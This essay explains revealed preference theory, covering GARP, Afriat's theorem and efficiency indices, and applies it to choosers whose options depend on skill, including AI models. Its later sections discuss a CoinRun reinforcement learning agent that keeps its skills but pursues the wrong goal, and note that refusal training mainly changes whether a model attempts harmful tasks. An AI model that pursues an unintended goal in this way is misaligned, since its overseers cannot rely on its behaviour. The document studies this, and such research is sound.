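# Inferring preferences from choices when ability limits the options

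## How economists infer preferences from choices

Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring what people want from what they choose. If a shopper buys apples when affordable pears are also available, that is evidence that the shopper likes apples at least as well as pears. If the shop had run out of pears, the same purchase would not be evidence of how the shopper ranks the two.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 for consumers who buy goods at posted prices. An analyst who knows the prices and how much a consumer spent can list what the consumer could have bought. Inferring preferences is harder when the available options depend on the chooser's skill. A novice who misses a winning chess move may not have had that move as an option in any useful sense, and a language model that fails a test may not have been able to pass it. Work on these harder cases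 takes most of its definitions from consumer theory.

### From a purchase to a preference

Each observation in choice data consists of a feasible set, which contains the options a chooser could have taken in a given situation, and the option the chooser took. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, write observation t as (xₜ, Bₜ), where Bₜ is the feasible set and xₜ is the choice from it.

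For a consumer, the options are bundles of goods. The bundle (2,4) holds two units of the first good and four of the second, and at prices (1,2) it costs 1×2 + 2×4 = 10. Economists write this sum as p·x. The budget set Bₜ contains every bundle y that would have cost no more than the chosen bundle xₜ, meaning pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ.

If the consumer chose xₜ when y was also in the budget set, the choice directly reveals xₜ preferred to y, written xₜ R y. This means only that the consumer likes xₜ at least as well as y. If y would have cost strictly less than xₜ, economists conclude that the consumer strictly prefers xₜ, written xₜ P y. This step assumes local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has a better one very close to it. If the consumer liked the cheaper y just as well as xₜ, some affordable bundle near y would have been better than xₜ, so xₜ could not have been the best affordable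 choice.

Economists also infer preferences by combining choices. Someone who picks x over y on Monday and y over z on Tuesday has indirectly revealed a preference for x over z, even if x and z never appeared in the same budget.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference says that if x is revealed preferred to y (x R y), then y cannot be strictly revealed preferred to x (y P x). The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this rule to chains of any length, so no sequence of revealed preferences may lead from a bundle back to itself if any step is strict. A cycle made only of weak steps is allowed, since the consumer may be indifferent among all the bundles in it. With two goods, the weak axiom and GARP are equivalent. With three or more, a consumer's choices can satisfy the weak axiom for every pair of purchases and still violate GARP through a longer cycle.

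### Two purchases that do not fit together

Suppose a consumer buys (2,4) when prices are (1,2), and buys (4,2) when prices are (2,1).

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Bundle passed over | Cost at the same prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2,4) | 10 | (4,2) | 8 |
| (2,1) | (4,2) | 10 | (2,4) | 8 |

On the first occasion, the consumer chose (2,4) when they could have bought (4,2) and had 2 left over. On the second, they chose (4,2) when they could have bought (2,4) and had 2 left over. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. Any utility function (a rule that gives each bundle a number, higher for better) would have to give (2,4) both a higher and a lower number than (4,2). The choices look odd even without algebra, because the consumer buys more of whichever good is more expensive.

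This kind of failure may occur because the consumer was careless or because their tastes changed between the two trips. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) remark in *Exact inference from finite market data* that such a failure does little to show the nature of the irrationality or the direction in which tastes changed.

GARP is also a pass-or-fail test, so it does not distinguish a consumer who fails by wasting a penny from one who fails by choosing at random. Afriat's efficiency index measures how severe a failure is. Demuynck and Hjertstrand's (2019) survey, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, defines the index by shrinking the budgets. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a bundle counts as passed over only if it cost no more than e times what the consumer spent. The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

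In the example, e = 0.9 sets the threshold at 9. Each rejected bundle cost 8, so both comparisons remain strict and still form a cycle. At e = 0.8 the threshold is exactly 8, so both comparisons become weak, and GARP permits a cycle of weak comparisons. Any larger e makes the comparisons strict again, so the index is 0.8.

The usual reading of the index is wasted money, here up to 20 percent of it. One can make this concrete with a utility function under which the waste really occurs. Let the utility of (a,b) be the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. Both purchased bundles then have a utility of 8, and at either set of prices 8 units of money would have been enough to reach that level. The consumer spent 10. (Spent well, the 10 would have bought a utility of 10, from a bundle with three and a third units of each good.)

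Demuynck and Hjertstrand also describe a "money pump" index, which measures the same failure by how much money a trader could extract from the consumer. The trader buys (4,2) for 8 at the first prices and sells it to the consumer for 10 at the second, then buys (2,4) for 8 at the second prices and sells it for 10 at the first. The trader's profit is 4, which is again a fifth of the consumer's total spending of 20. The two measures agree here because the example is symmetric, but they can differ in general.

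### Why the absence of cycles is enough

A consumer who maximizes a stable, non-satiated preference will satisfy GARP, because utility cannot keep rising along a chain of choices that returns to its starting point. The converse, that choices satisfying GARP can be explained by such a preference, is more surprising, and economists took about thirty years to put it in usable form, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand recount. Samuelson's weak axiom supplied a necessary condition in 1938. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to cover chains of choices and showed that the stronger axiom captures everything utility maximization implies. Both assumed that the analyst could see the consumer's whole demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases, which is what analysts actually have. Hal Varian later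 named Afriat's condition GARP and supplied a fast way to check it. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), Varian aimed to test for utility maximization, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

Economists say that a preference rationalizes the data if maximizing it over the stated feasible sets would produce the observed choices. By Afriat's theorem, the following four statements about a finite list of purchases are either all true or all false:

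1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalizes the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the data.

A concave function is, roughly, one with diminishing returns. The third statement contains the Afriat inequalities. One can read uₜ as the utility the consumer reached at observation t, and λₜ as the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought. At the prices of observation t, bundle xₛ would have cost pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) more than xₜ, the bundle bought.

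For each of the two purchases above, that difference is 8 − 10 = −2, so the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ's can satisfy.

When there are no forbidden cycles, a solution always exists, and Dziewulski and colleagues give a short proof that builds it from the top down. They sort the purchased bundles into levels, which is possible because the strict comparisons never loop. The top level contains the bundles to which no other bundle is strictly superior, counting indirect comparisons. The next level contains those to which only top-level bundles are strictly superior, and so on down. They then assign utility numbers to the top level and work downward, choosing utilities at each level low enough to satisfy the inequalities that the higher bundles impose.

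The remaining inequalities run from lower bundles to higher ones. When the consumer bought a bundle on a low level, every bundle on a higher level must have been too expensive. Otherwise the purchase would have revealed the low bundle preferred to the high one, and the sorting would have come out differently. So the cost difference is positive, and a large enough λ makes the inequality hold. For two bundles on the same level, GARP implies that neither was strictly cheaper at the other's prices, so equal utilities satisfy the inequalities.

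That gives utilities only for the bundles the consumer bought. We can extend them to any bundle x by defining its utility as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all observations t. If the consumer could have afforded x at observation t, the value for that observation is at most uₜ, so the utility of x is also at most uₜ. The Afriat inequalities ensure that the bundle bought, xₜ, has utility exactly uₜ. So under this one utility function, no bundle the consumer could have afforded at any observation was better than the one they bought.

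### Consistent, rationalizable, identified

Choices pass the GARP test if they are consistent with one another. Afriat's theorem shows that, for consumers who can buy any fraction of a good, choices pass the test exactly when some preference would produce them. The theorem does not settle whether other preferences would produce the same choices, so passing the test is not enough to identify a consumer's preference.

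Even the link between the first two depends on what the analyst assumes. A consumer who is indifferent among all bundles might choose anything, so complete indifference rationalizes every possible dataset. Asking whether a dataset can be rationalized is therefore informative only if the analyst rules out such preferences, as the theorem does by assuming local non-satiation.

Choices can also violate GARP when the shopper is picking the best bundle they can afford. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who can buy only whole units. The shopper buys one unit of the first good at prices (3,2) and one unit of the second at prices (2,3). Each time the other good was cheaper, so the choices violate GARP when the analyst computes it from prices. Yet a shopper who wants as many items as possible could have made both purchases, because a budget of three buys only one item at either set of prices.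 The analyst infers a strict preference over the cheaper good by assuming that the money saved could buy a slightly better bundle, but in whole units no such bundle is affordable.

A preference is identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and partly identified if they only narrow it down to a set of possibilities. Suppose the earlier consumer, whose choices violated GARP, had made the opposite purchases, buying (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1). Each purchase now costs 8, and the other bundle would have cost 10, which the consumer could not afford. GARP holds because the data contain no comparison between the two bundles. The Afriat inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂. If both λ's are 1, the utility of (2,4) can be anywhere from 2 below that of (4,2) to 2 above it. The consumer may prefer either bundle or be indifferent, and a well-behaved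 utility function exists for each case.

Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2017) observe in *Revealed Price Preference* that the non-satiated utility functions that rationalize a dataset all rank two purchased bundles the same way only if the data reveal that ranking, directly or through a chain of comparisons. Otherwise, some of these functions rank the two bundles differently. By Afriat's theorem, if any non-satiated utility function rationalizes a finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets, a concave one does too, so such data can never show that a consumer's utility is not concave.

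More data help, within limits. Kübler and colleagues point out that for any fixed number of observations, there are always two bundles that the consumer ranks strictly but the analyst cannot rank. They also prove that if the consumer's preference is smooth, and purchases continue until they fill out a region of possible bundles, then finitely many purchases are enough to reveal any given strict preference within that region. The number needed depends on the pair of bundles, so no fixed number is enough for all pairs.

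Indifference is a harder obstacle. Someone who is indifferent between y and z might always pick z, and an observer would mistake this for a preference. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, conclude that fully identifying preferences requires seeing every option the chooser would have been content with, whereas ordinary data contain only the one they took. Gorno (2019), in *Revealed preference and identification*, studies the case where the analyst sees only some of the best options, finds that this makes preferences much harder to recover, and gives conditions under which they can still be identified.

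A partial answer is enough for many practical purposes. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, reports that revealed preference methods can put tight bounds on how demand responds to prices and on how much welfare consumers lose from a tax change, and that these bounds work well in practice.

### Tests that almost anyone would pass

The swapped purchases passed GARP only because the buyer never had a choice between the two bundles. Passing is strong evidence of a stable preference only if a chooser without one would probably have failed.

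The standard measure of the test's power, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand credit to Stephen Bronars, is the probability that a consumer who spends the whole budget at random violates GARP. In the first example, with 10 to spend, the two budget lines cross where the consumer buys equal amounts of both goods, and one third of each line lies inside the other budget. The consumer violates GARP only when both purchases fall in those thirds. If spending is uniformly random, that happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the consumer would look rational eight times out of nine.

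Other budgets make the test weaker. At prices (1,9) and (9,1), the overlapping part of each budget line shrinks to a tenth of the line, and the test's power falls to one in a hundred. If prices stay the same and only spending changes, the smaller budget sits entirely inside the larger one. The smaller purchase was affordable on the larger budget, but the larger purchase was not affordable on the smaller one, so no behaviour can produce a cycle. The same thing happens outside shopping when feasible sets are very narrow or share no options. A person who chooses between tea and coffee in the morning and between the bus and the train in the evening cannot contradict themselves, and a set with a single option yields no comparison.

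A high pass rate therefore means little unless we know the test's power. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend a score called predictive success, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of random choosers who would pass. If 90 percent of a sample passed the two-budget test above, the score would be 0.90 − 0.89, or about 0.01, so the model of rational choice would have done barely better than a model of random choice. More purchases and budget lines that cross in more places raise the power. An analyst designing an experiment can arrange for both, but one working with existing shop records is limited to the crossings that past prices happened to produce.

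### Feasible sets that are not budgets

Straight budget lines are a special case, since shops give quantity discounts, governments ration goods, and other players' moves in a game can limit what is attainable. Forges and Minelli extend Afriat's theorem to budget sets with curved boundaries, including sets that are not convex. They mainly require that any bundle smaller than a feasible one is also feasible. They describe each set by a function gₜ that is zero at the chosen bundle, negative or zero at every feasible bundle, and increasing in the quantity of goods. When gₜ(xₛ) replaces the cost difference pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ), the Afriat inequalities carry over, and so does their equivalence to GARP, but the resulting utility function need not be concave.

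Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, go further and let the options be anything, such as lotteries, payments spread over time or public policies, and the feasible sets be any collections of them. Without prices, the analyst can't infer a strict preference from the fact that a rejected option was strictly cheaper. The analyst instead supplies a dominance order, which ranks one option above another when everybody would agree it is better. For example, more of every good is better than less, and a lottery that improves the odds of every prize is better than one that doesn't. A choice is then strictly revealed preferred to an option y if the feasible set contained something that dominates y. With these comparisons, GARP is again necessary and sufficient for the choices to be rationalized by a preference that respects the dominance order.

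The new definition resolves the puzzle of the whole-unit shopper. In each situation the feasible set held three options: nothing, one unit of the first good, or one unit of the second. None of these dominates a single unit of either good, so neither choice is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The cycle therefore contains only weak steps, and the test gives the right result.

The dominance version of GARP can also detect mistakes that ordinary GARP misses. Dziewulski and colleagues imagine someone who buys claims to money in two equally likely states of the world, at prices (2,1). The person buys (1,0), which pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. The same 2 units of money could have bought (0,2), which gives an equal chance of twice the prize. A single purchase can never violate ordinary GARP, but this one violates the dominance version because a plainly better option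 was affordable.

### What the analyst has to know

Moving from budget lines to arbitrary sets removed almost every assumption about the form of the options, but economists still assume that the analyst knows which options were feasible. Whether xₜ R y holds depends on whether y was in Bₜ. GARP and the Afriat inequalities are built from these comparisons, the efficiency index comes from shrinking the sets, and the power of a test depends on how the sets overlap.

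Even in consumer research, economists partly assume which options a household could afford. A typical dataset covers only some of what a household buys, such as groceries. Deb and colleagues note that the household's true budget, allowing for saving and borrowing, is never observed. Economists usually treat whatever the household spent on groceries as its grocery budget. This is legitimate if the household ranks baskets of groceries in the same way whatever else it buys, an assumption called weak separability. The assumption is doubtful if, for example, a household that eats out more wants different food at home. Still, the analyst can use receipts and posted prices to work out which other baskets the same money would have bought. An option that depends on the chooser's skill has no posted price, so the analyst needs some other way to establish that it was in the feasible set.

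## What counts as an option the chooser can take

The economist Amartya Sen contrasted a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, so a record of their meals would be identical. But the fasting person could have eaten and chose not to, which is evidence that something else, perhaps a religious duty or a political protest, mattered more to them than food. The starving person had no food to refuse, so we learn nothing about their priorities from their not eating.

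*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) builds the same idea into a computer model that infers goals from movement. The model was tested on tasks based on what infants expect of others. In each task, a figure heads for one of several objects, and the model estimates how likely the figure is to choose each one. If an object is out of reach, the model sets its probability to zero and scales the others up until they sum to one. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for a blue object and 0.2 for a red one, and a barrier then surrounds the blue one. The probability of going to the red object becomes 1, as it would from any starting value above zero, so the figure's move to the red object gives no evidence for revising the estimates. On tasks with an unreachable object, the model correctly identified the more plausible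 of two episodes 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.6 percent for the best of three neural networks.

The barriers in these tasks are visible, and the model assumes that the figure knows about them. It is harder to decide whether limited skill removes an option.

### Turning the dial and opening the safe

In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know its ten-digit combination. She is physically able to enter the correct digits, and that would open the safe. Most people would still say that she can't open it.

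An analyst who puts "open the safe" in Maisy's feasible set gets strange results. Suppose the safe holds a million dollars that she may keep, and she walks away. The analyst would have to conclude that she turned down a million dollars for nothing. The dominance version of GARP forbids passing over a plainly better feasible option, so that single choice would make her irrational. But she did nothing odd, because all she could do was guess the combination. If she considers every ten-digit number equally likely, one guess has a one in ten billion chance of success and is worth a hundredth of a cent on average. Walking away reveals only that she didn't think a guess was worth the effort.

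Schwarz concludes that "can" has two senses here. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because she could decide to do something (enter 448-961-5237) that would open it. She can't open it "transparently", because she doesn't know which decision would have that effect. Schwarz argues that the transparent sense is the relevant one for what Maisy ought to do, because advising her to open the safe would be useless, however much good would come of opening it. The transparent sense is also the better one for inferring preferences. If someone tells Maisy the combination, her feasible set grows, even though the safe and her physical abilities haven't changed. If she still walks away, we can begin to infer how much she wants the money.

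The same mistake can occur in more ordinary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack (presumably face down) but can't pick a red one on request. His feasible set holds one option, a random draw. If he draws a red card, an analyst who lists red and black as two options will infer that he likes red at least as well as black.

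### Availability, know-how, noticing and reliable success

Maisy is missing an option because she doesn't know something. Options can also be missing for other reasons, and an analyst needs different evidence to detect each reason.

The most obvious limit is physical. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has what philosophers call the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability. A feasible set should include only options the chooser has the specific ability to take, since revealed preference concerns what the chooser could have done on that occasion. Physical ability and know-how don't always go together. Maisy has working hands but doesn't know the combination, while a retired ski instructor who is no longer physically able to ski may still know how to ski well enough to teach it.

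Being able to take an option is also different from noticing that it is available. Schwarz describes Dotty, who is in a room whose only door is unlocked but who believes it is locked. He counts her as able to open it, even in the transparent sense, because she knows exactly what she would do if opening it were possible. That verdict is sensible for deciding whether to advise her to leave, but it would be a mistake to infer from her staying that she likes the room.

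Economists usually assume that a decision maker correctly identifies the objects on offer, and *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) lists this as a standard assumption. In one of the paper's examples, someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile and chooses A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is better, but the person never read the files and likes to take whatever is on top. Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options that a chooser notices and compares, and they have ways of inferring it from choices.

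A single success or failure does not show whether someone has an ability, because luck also affects the result. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, and a good golfer may miss an easy putt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Romy Jaster's proposal that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. An analyst inferring preferences from choices may not have to decide what proportion is high enough. If a golfer would sink a long putt one time in ten but plays a safe shot instead, she has turned down a one-in-ten chance of sinking it. The analyst can include that chance in the golfer's feasible set, provided someone has measured her success rate.

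The golfer's own estimate matters too. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* quotes the philosopher Brian Hedden's example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast creek. She is able to wade across, and that would be the best thing to do, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks that she ought not to ford the creek. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than outward actions. On that view, Jane's options are deciding to wade, deciding to look for a crossing upstream and deciding to turn back. If she turns back, the analyst learns that she prefers turning back to *attempting* the creek, given how likely she thinks she is to make it. Her skill no longer limits the feasible set, but her choice depends on her beliefs about what will happen, which the analyst can't see either.

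Hedden also wants a person's options to depend only on their state of mind. Koon (2020) objects to this in *Options Must Be External*. A hidden device could be set to stop Jane from deciding to wade if she were about to do so. Her mind would be the same with or without the device, but with it she couldn't make that decision. Koon argues that because such a device is always possible, Hedden's requirements would leave nobody with any options. If Koon is right, even knowing everything a chooser thinks would not be enough to list what they can do.

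A workable test for inferring preferences is whether the chooser, with the same skill and knowledge, would have brought about the outcome if they had wanted it more. Maisy fails this test because she would only have guessed, however keen she was. Dotty might pass, since someone desperate to leave would at least try the handle. If she does, her staying shows that leaving was not worth the effort of trying it. The test is related to the oldest philosophical account of ability.

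### Would it succeed if it tried?

According to the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore defended in 1912, people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and they spend much of the paper on what "tried" could mean for a system that may have no will.

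A language model that answers 57 to "23 + 34" may have added the numbers, or it may have followed an instruction in the prompt to answer 57 to any question. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at addition if aiming at addition is the best explanation of it, and they offer a behavioural test. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that affects the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the evaluator changes something that doesn't, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. A model that is following the instruction fails the test because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24.

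To measure a capability, the evaluator gives the model many problems while varying background conditions such as the wording of the prompt and the method of drawing an answer from the model's probabilities. The evaluator discards outputs that were not attempts and scores the rest. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds at its attempts under at least one set of conditions.

Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often the model tries to do the harmful thing, and has little effect on whether it would succeed if it tried. If so, a model that declines is closer to a person who fasts but could eat than to one who starves because there is no food.

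The old counterexamples to the conditional analysis also apply to models, though. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, so the conditional analysis implies that he could, but he seems to lack the ability because he can't bring himself to choose it. Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt could ever make it try to produce any. We would probably say that training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest that their account could adopt a fix from the philosophy of ability, which is to ask whether some action practically available to the model would lead to the result. They measure practical availability by how probable the action is for that model.

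This repair is dangerous for revealed preference because actions that an agent strongly dislikes are also improbable. If improbable actions are removed from the feasible set, the more firmly an agent rejects an option, the less that rejection counts as a choice. An agent with perfectly firm values would have no alternatives to what it does, so nobody could infer its values from its behaviour.

### Does "trying" already presuppose a goal?

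Using the conditional account to work out an agent's goals looks circular. The objection runs as follows.

1. To infer an agent's goals from its choices, we have to know what else it could have done.
2. On the conditional account, it could have done X only if it would reliably have succeeded had it tried to do X.
3. To test this, we have to find cases in which it tried, since a failure without an attempt is no evidence of inability.
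4. To call an output an attempt at X is to say that the agent was aiming at X, which is a claim about its goals.
5. So we have to know the agent's goals before we can infer them.

The weak point is the move from premise 4 to the conclusion. Harding and Sharadin's test supports only a claim about a small, local aim. If a model is adding when it answers 57, we know which task it is performing at that moment. We don't know whether it would rather add than write poetry, or whether it would still give the right sum if a wrong one were rewarded more. Revealed preference is meant to recover rankings of this sort. An evaluator can establish the local aim without any view about these rankings, by watching how the output responds to changes in the question. The evaluator can therefore first show, with clear instructions and nothing at stake, that a model can add. If the model later gives a wrong sum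 when wrong sums are rewarded, there is a good case that the right answer was in its feasible set and that the model passed it over.

In this form the reply seems right, but it works better for successes than for failures. Suppose a model's answers are always one too low. It gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34, and sticks to these answers when the evaluator rewords the questions. It passes both checks for trying to add, so perhaps it is trying to add and failing. But it also passes both checks for trying to compute the sum minus one, and it does that correctly every time. Harding and Sharadin concede that a purely behavioural test can't separate aims that always lead to the same behaviour, and they suggest looking inside the model as well. This matters a great deal for revealed preference, because the options in dispute are always ones the agent did not take.

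A model that can do a task on one occasion may not be able to do it on another. For example, it may add reliably when it is prompted to write out its working, and badly when it has to answer at once. Its general ability is the same in both cases, but its specific ability depends on the prompt, which the model did not choose.

### Candidate feasible sets for an AI agent

When people say that an AI agent could have acted differently, they may have any of these sets in mind:

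- every sequence of actions that its interface permits, such as every series of button presses in a game or every possible string of text
- every policy that its network could represent, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, and the network can represent it if some setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would produce it
- every policy that better prompting or a modest amount of retraining would bring out
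- the single policy that it has now

Treating every output the interface permits as an option repeats the mistake about Maisy's dial. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and produces text by picking each fragment at random. It has a tiny chance of writing a correct proof of any given theorem. Its interface permits the same outputs as a capable language model's with the same vocabulary, so if the interface determined the feasible set, both would have the same options. Every wrong answer from either would then reveal that it liked the wrong answer at least as much as the right one.

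If every policy that the network could represent counts as an option, the chooser is the training process rather than the agent, since an agent does not ordinarily pick its own weights. When a network ends up with a worse policy than one it could have represented, that is evidence about the training method and data, and only indirectly about what the agent wants.

Counting whatever prompting or modest retraining would bring out as an option is closest to the conditional account, but the boundary depends on how much effort the analyst allows. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if it can be elicited by prompting or by steering, which means intervening on the model's internal activity as it runs, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin also allow for some retraining. If a model needs very little compared with its original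 training, they take this as indirect evidence that it had the capability all along, though they regard the retrained model as strictly a new one. With no limit on retraining, the set of options would grow to include every policy that training could find. Analysts therefore have to state how much effort they allow, much as researchers who measure how fully a language model uses its capabilities must first fix a ceiling, and the inferred preferences may change with that choice.

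If the feasible set contains only the agent's current policy, the agent has not chosen that policy over any other. Every reward function (a numerical description of a goal) therefore fits its behaviour equally well, as researchers have argued formally.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an inferred preference depends on which set of options the analyst picks. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's policy so that it earns more reward. The coin gave a reward of 10 and nothing else gave any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level,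 next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They suggest that this agent had learned to move right, but that does not settle whether it preferred moving right to getting the coin.

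| Feasible set | Was getting the moved coin feasible? | What running past it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences the interface permits | Yes | The agent likes running on at least as well as getting the coin |
| Policies the network could represent | Yes, judging by agents with different training | How training selects among policies |
| Policies that prompting or modest retraining would bring out | Unknown | A preference for running on, if getting the coin was feasible; otherwise nothing |
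| The current policy | No | Nothing about preferences |

Agents trained on more varied levels show that this kind of network was clearly able to learn to seek the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level. But in the original levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues think moving right was probably easier to learn.

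It is harder to say what the agent would have done after modest retraining. The agents that saw 2 percent varied levels did so during their original training, so their success does not show how little extra training a finished coin-ignoring agent would need. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent that trained on the original levels, kept learning in levels with moved coins without any information about reward there, and ended up seeking the coin. That agent used a different algorithm, called ACE, so its success is weak evidence about the original one. Evaluators also could not test the CoinRun agent by asking it to fetch the coin, as they can ask a language model to take an option it passed over.

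Even if a little retraining had worked, it might have given the agent a new goal or taught it to recognize a coin that isn't beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained on a fixed coin might fail to recognize one elsewhere. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come, and found that its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. We would expect this result if the system registered the coin but gave it no value, or if it never registered the coin. The system probably registered the coin to some extent, because the agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible to it.

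Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of a path: an agent pursuing some reward, or a "device" running a fixed policy. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and a probability of about 0.07 for a path that followed a memorized route and ended up stranded. The test separates purposeful from aimless movement, but it does not show that the agent could have pursued a different goal. One common formula for the agent explanation makes a path more probable the more reward it earns relative to all other possible paths, which in effect assumes that the agent could have taken any of them.

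The same assumption affects the most striking result of the CoinRun study. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it got that far, and they concluded that its goal was to move right. This assumes the agent could have stopped at the wall or come back to it. But each training episode had ended when the character reached the coin, right beside the wall, so the agent had never needed to learn to stop there. If all it knew how to do at that point was keep running, it would have gone through the wall whatever its goal was.

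## Why an unknown feasible set leaves preferences undetermined

The CoinRun agent's apparent preference changed with the feasible set that the analyst assumed. An analyst who doesn't know the feasible set can't recover it from the choices by looking for sets under which those choices make sense, because such sets exist for any choices and any preference.

### Feasible sets that fit anything

Suppose we observe the choices x₁, x₂ and so on but know nothing about the alternatives. Each feasible set could then have been Bₜ = {xₜ}, with the chosen option as the only one. Any preference ranks xₜ best in that set, so any preference rationalizes the data.

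The feasible sets don't have to be this small. We can start with every conceivable option and delete only those that our preference ranks above the chosen one. The remaining set may be large, and the chosen option is still the best in it. Someone who eats plain rice every night may prefer steak if they could never get it.

The same freedom can make inconsistent choices consistent. The consumer in the earlier example bought (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1), and each time the other bundle would have cost 8 out of a budget of 10. Now suppose that on the first trip this person could carry at most three units of the first good. They could afford (4,2) but couldn't carry it home, so buying (2,4) no longer reveals which bundle they prefer. The second trip still reveals a strict preference for (4,2), but a single comparison can't form a cycle, so the choices satisfy GARP.

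A limit of three units can explain the choices only if the buyer has unusual tastes, such as non-concave utility, because they took only two units when they could have carried three. The bundle (4,3) costs exactly 10 on the first trip. If the buyer's utility is concave and they liked (4,3) better than (2,4), they also liked the halfway bundle (3,3.5) better than (2,4). That bundle costs 10 too, and they could have carried it, so they would have bought it. So they like (2,4) at least as well as (4,3), and therefore better than (4,2), which contradicts their choice on the second trip.

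An ordinary buyer could make both choices if the first trip had a limit of two units of the first good. Suppose the buyer likes to spend four fifths of their money on that good. On the first trip they would want eight units but could get only two, so they would spend the rest on four units of the second good. On the second trip, with no limit, they would buy (4,2). So assumptions about the shape of preferences do restrict which feasible sets an analyst can invent, but if each set contains only the chosen option, the choices still fit every concave utility function.

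Machine learning researchers meet the same problem when they try to learn both an expert's goal and the constraints the expert obeys. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method for learning a constraint from an expert's behaviour, but the user has to supply the reward function because many combinations of reward and constraint would produce the same behaviour. The researchers expect that if the expert made mistakes, their method would find some other constraint under which those mistakes were optimal. Similarly, the inconsistent shopper's choices become optimal if we assume the carrying limit.

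### Leaving options out and letting impossible ones in

Analysts usually only partly know the feasible set. Suppose an exact maximizer picked x from the true feasible set B, while the analyst works with a different set A.

If every option in A was feasible, every comparison the analyst draws is true, because the chooser found nothing in B better than x and B contains everything in A. Strict comparisons are also true, because if A contains an option that dominates y, the chooser could have chosen something better than y. By leaving options out, the analyst loses only the comparisons with those options and never causes an exact maximizer to fail GARP.

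If A contains an option z that the chooser could not have taken, the analyst will infer that x is at least as good as z, which the choice does not support. In the example of the buyer who could carry only two units, an analyst who saw just the first trip and overlooked the limit would conclude that the buyer prefers (2,4) to (4,2), when the reverse is true. The analyst would have no sign of the mistake, because one purchase can't violate GARP. An analyst who saw both trips would notice a violation, but would probably attribute it to irrationality.

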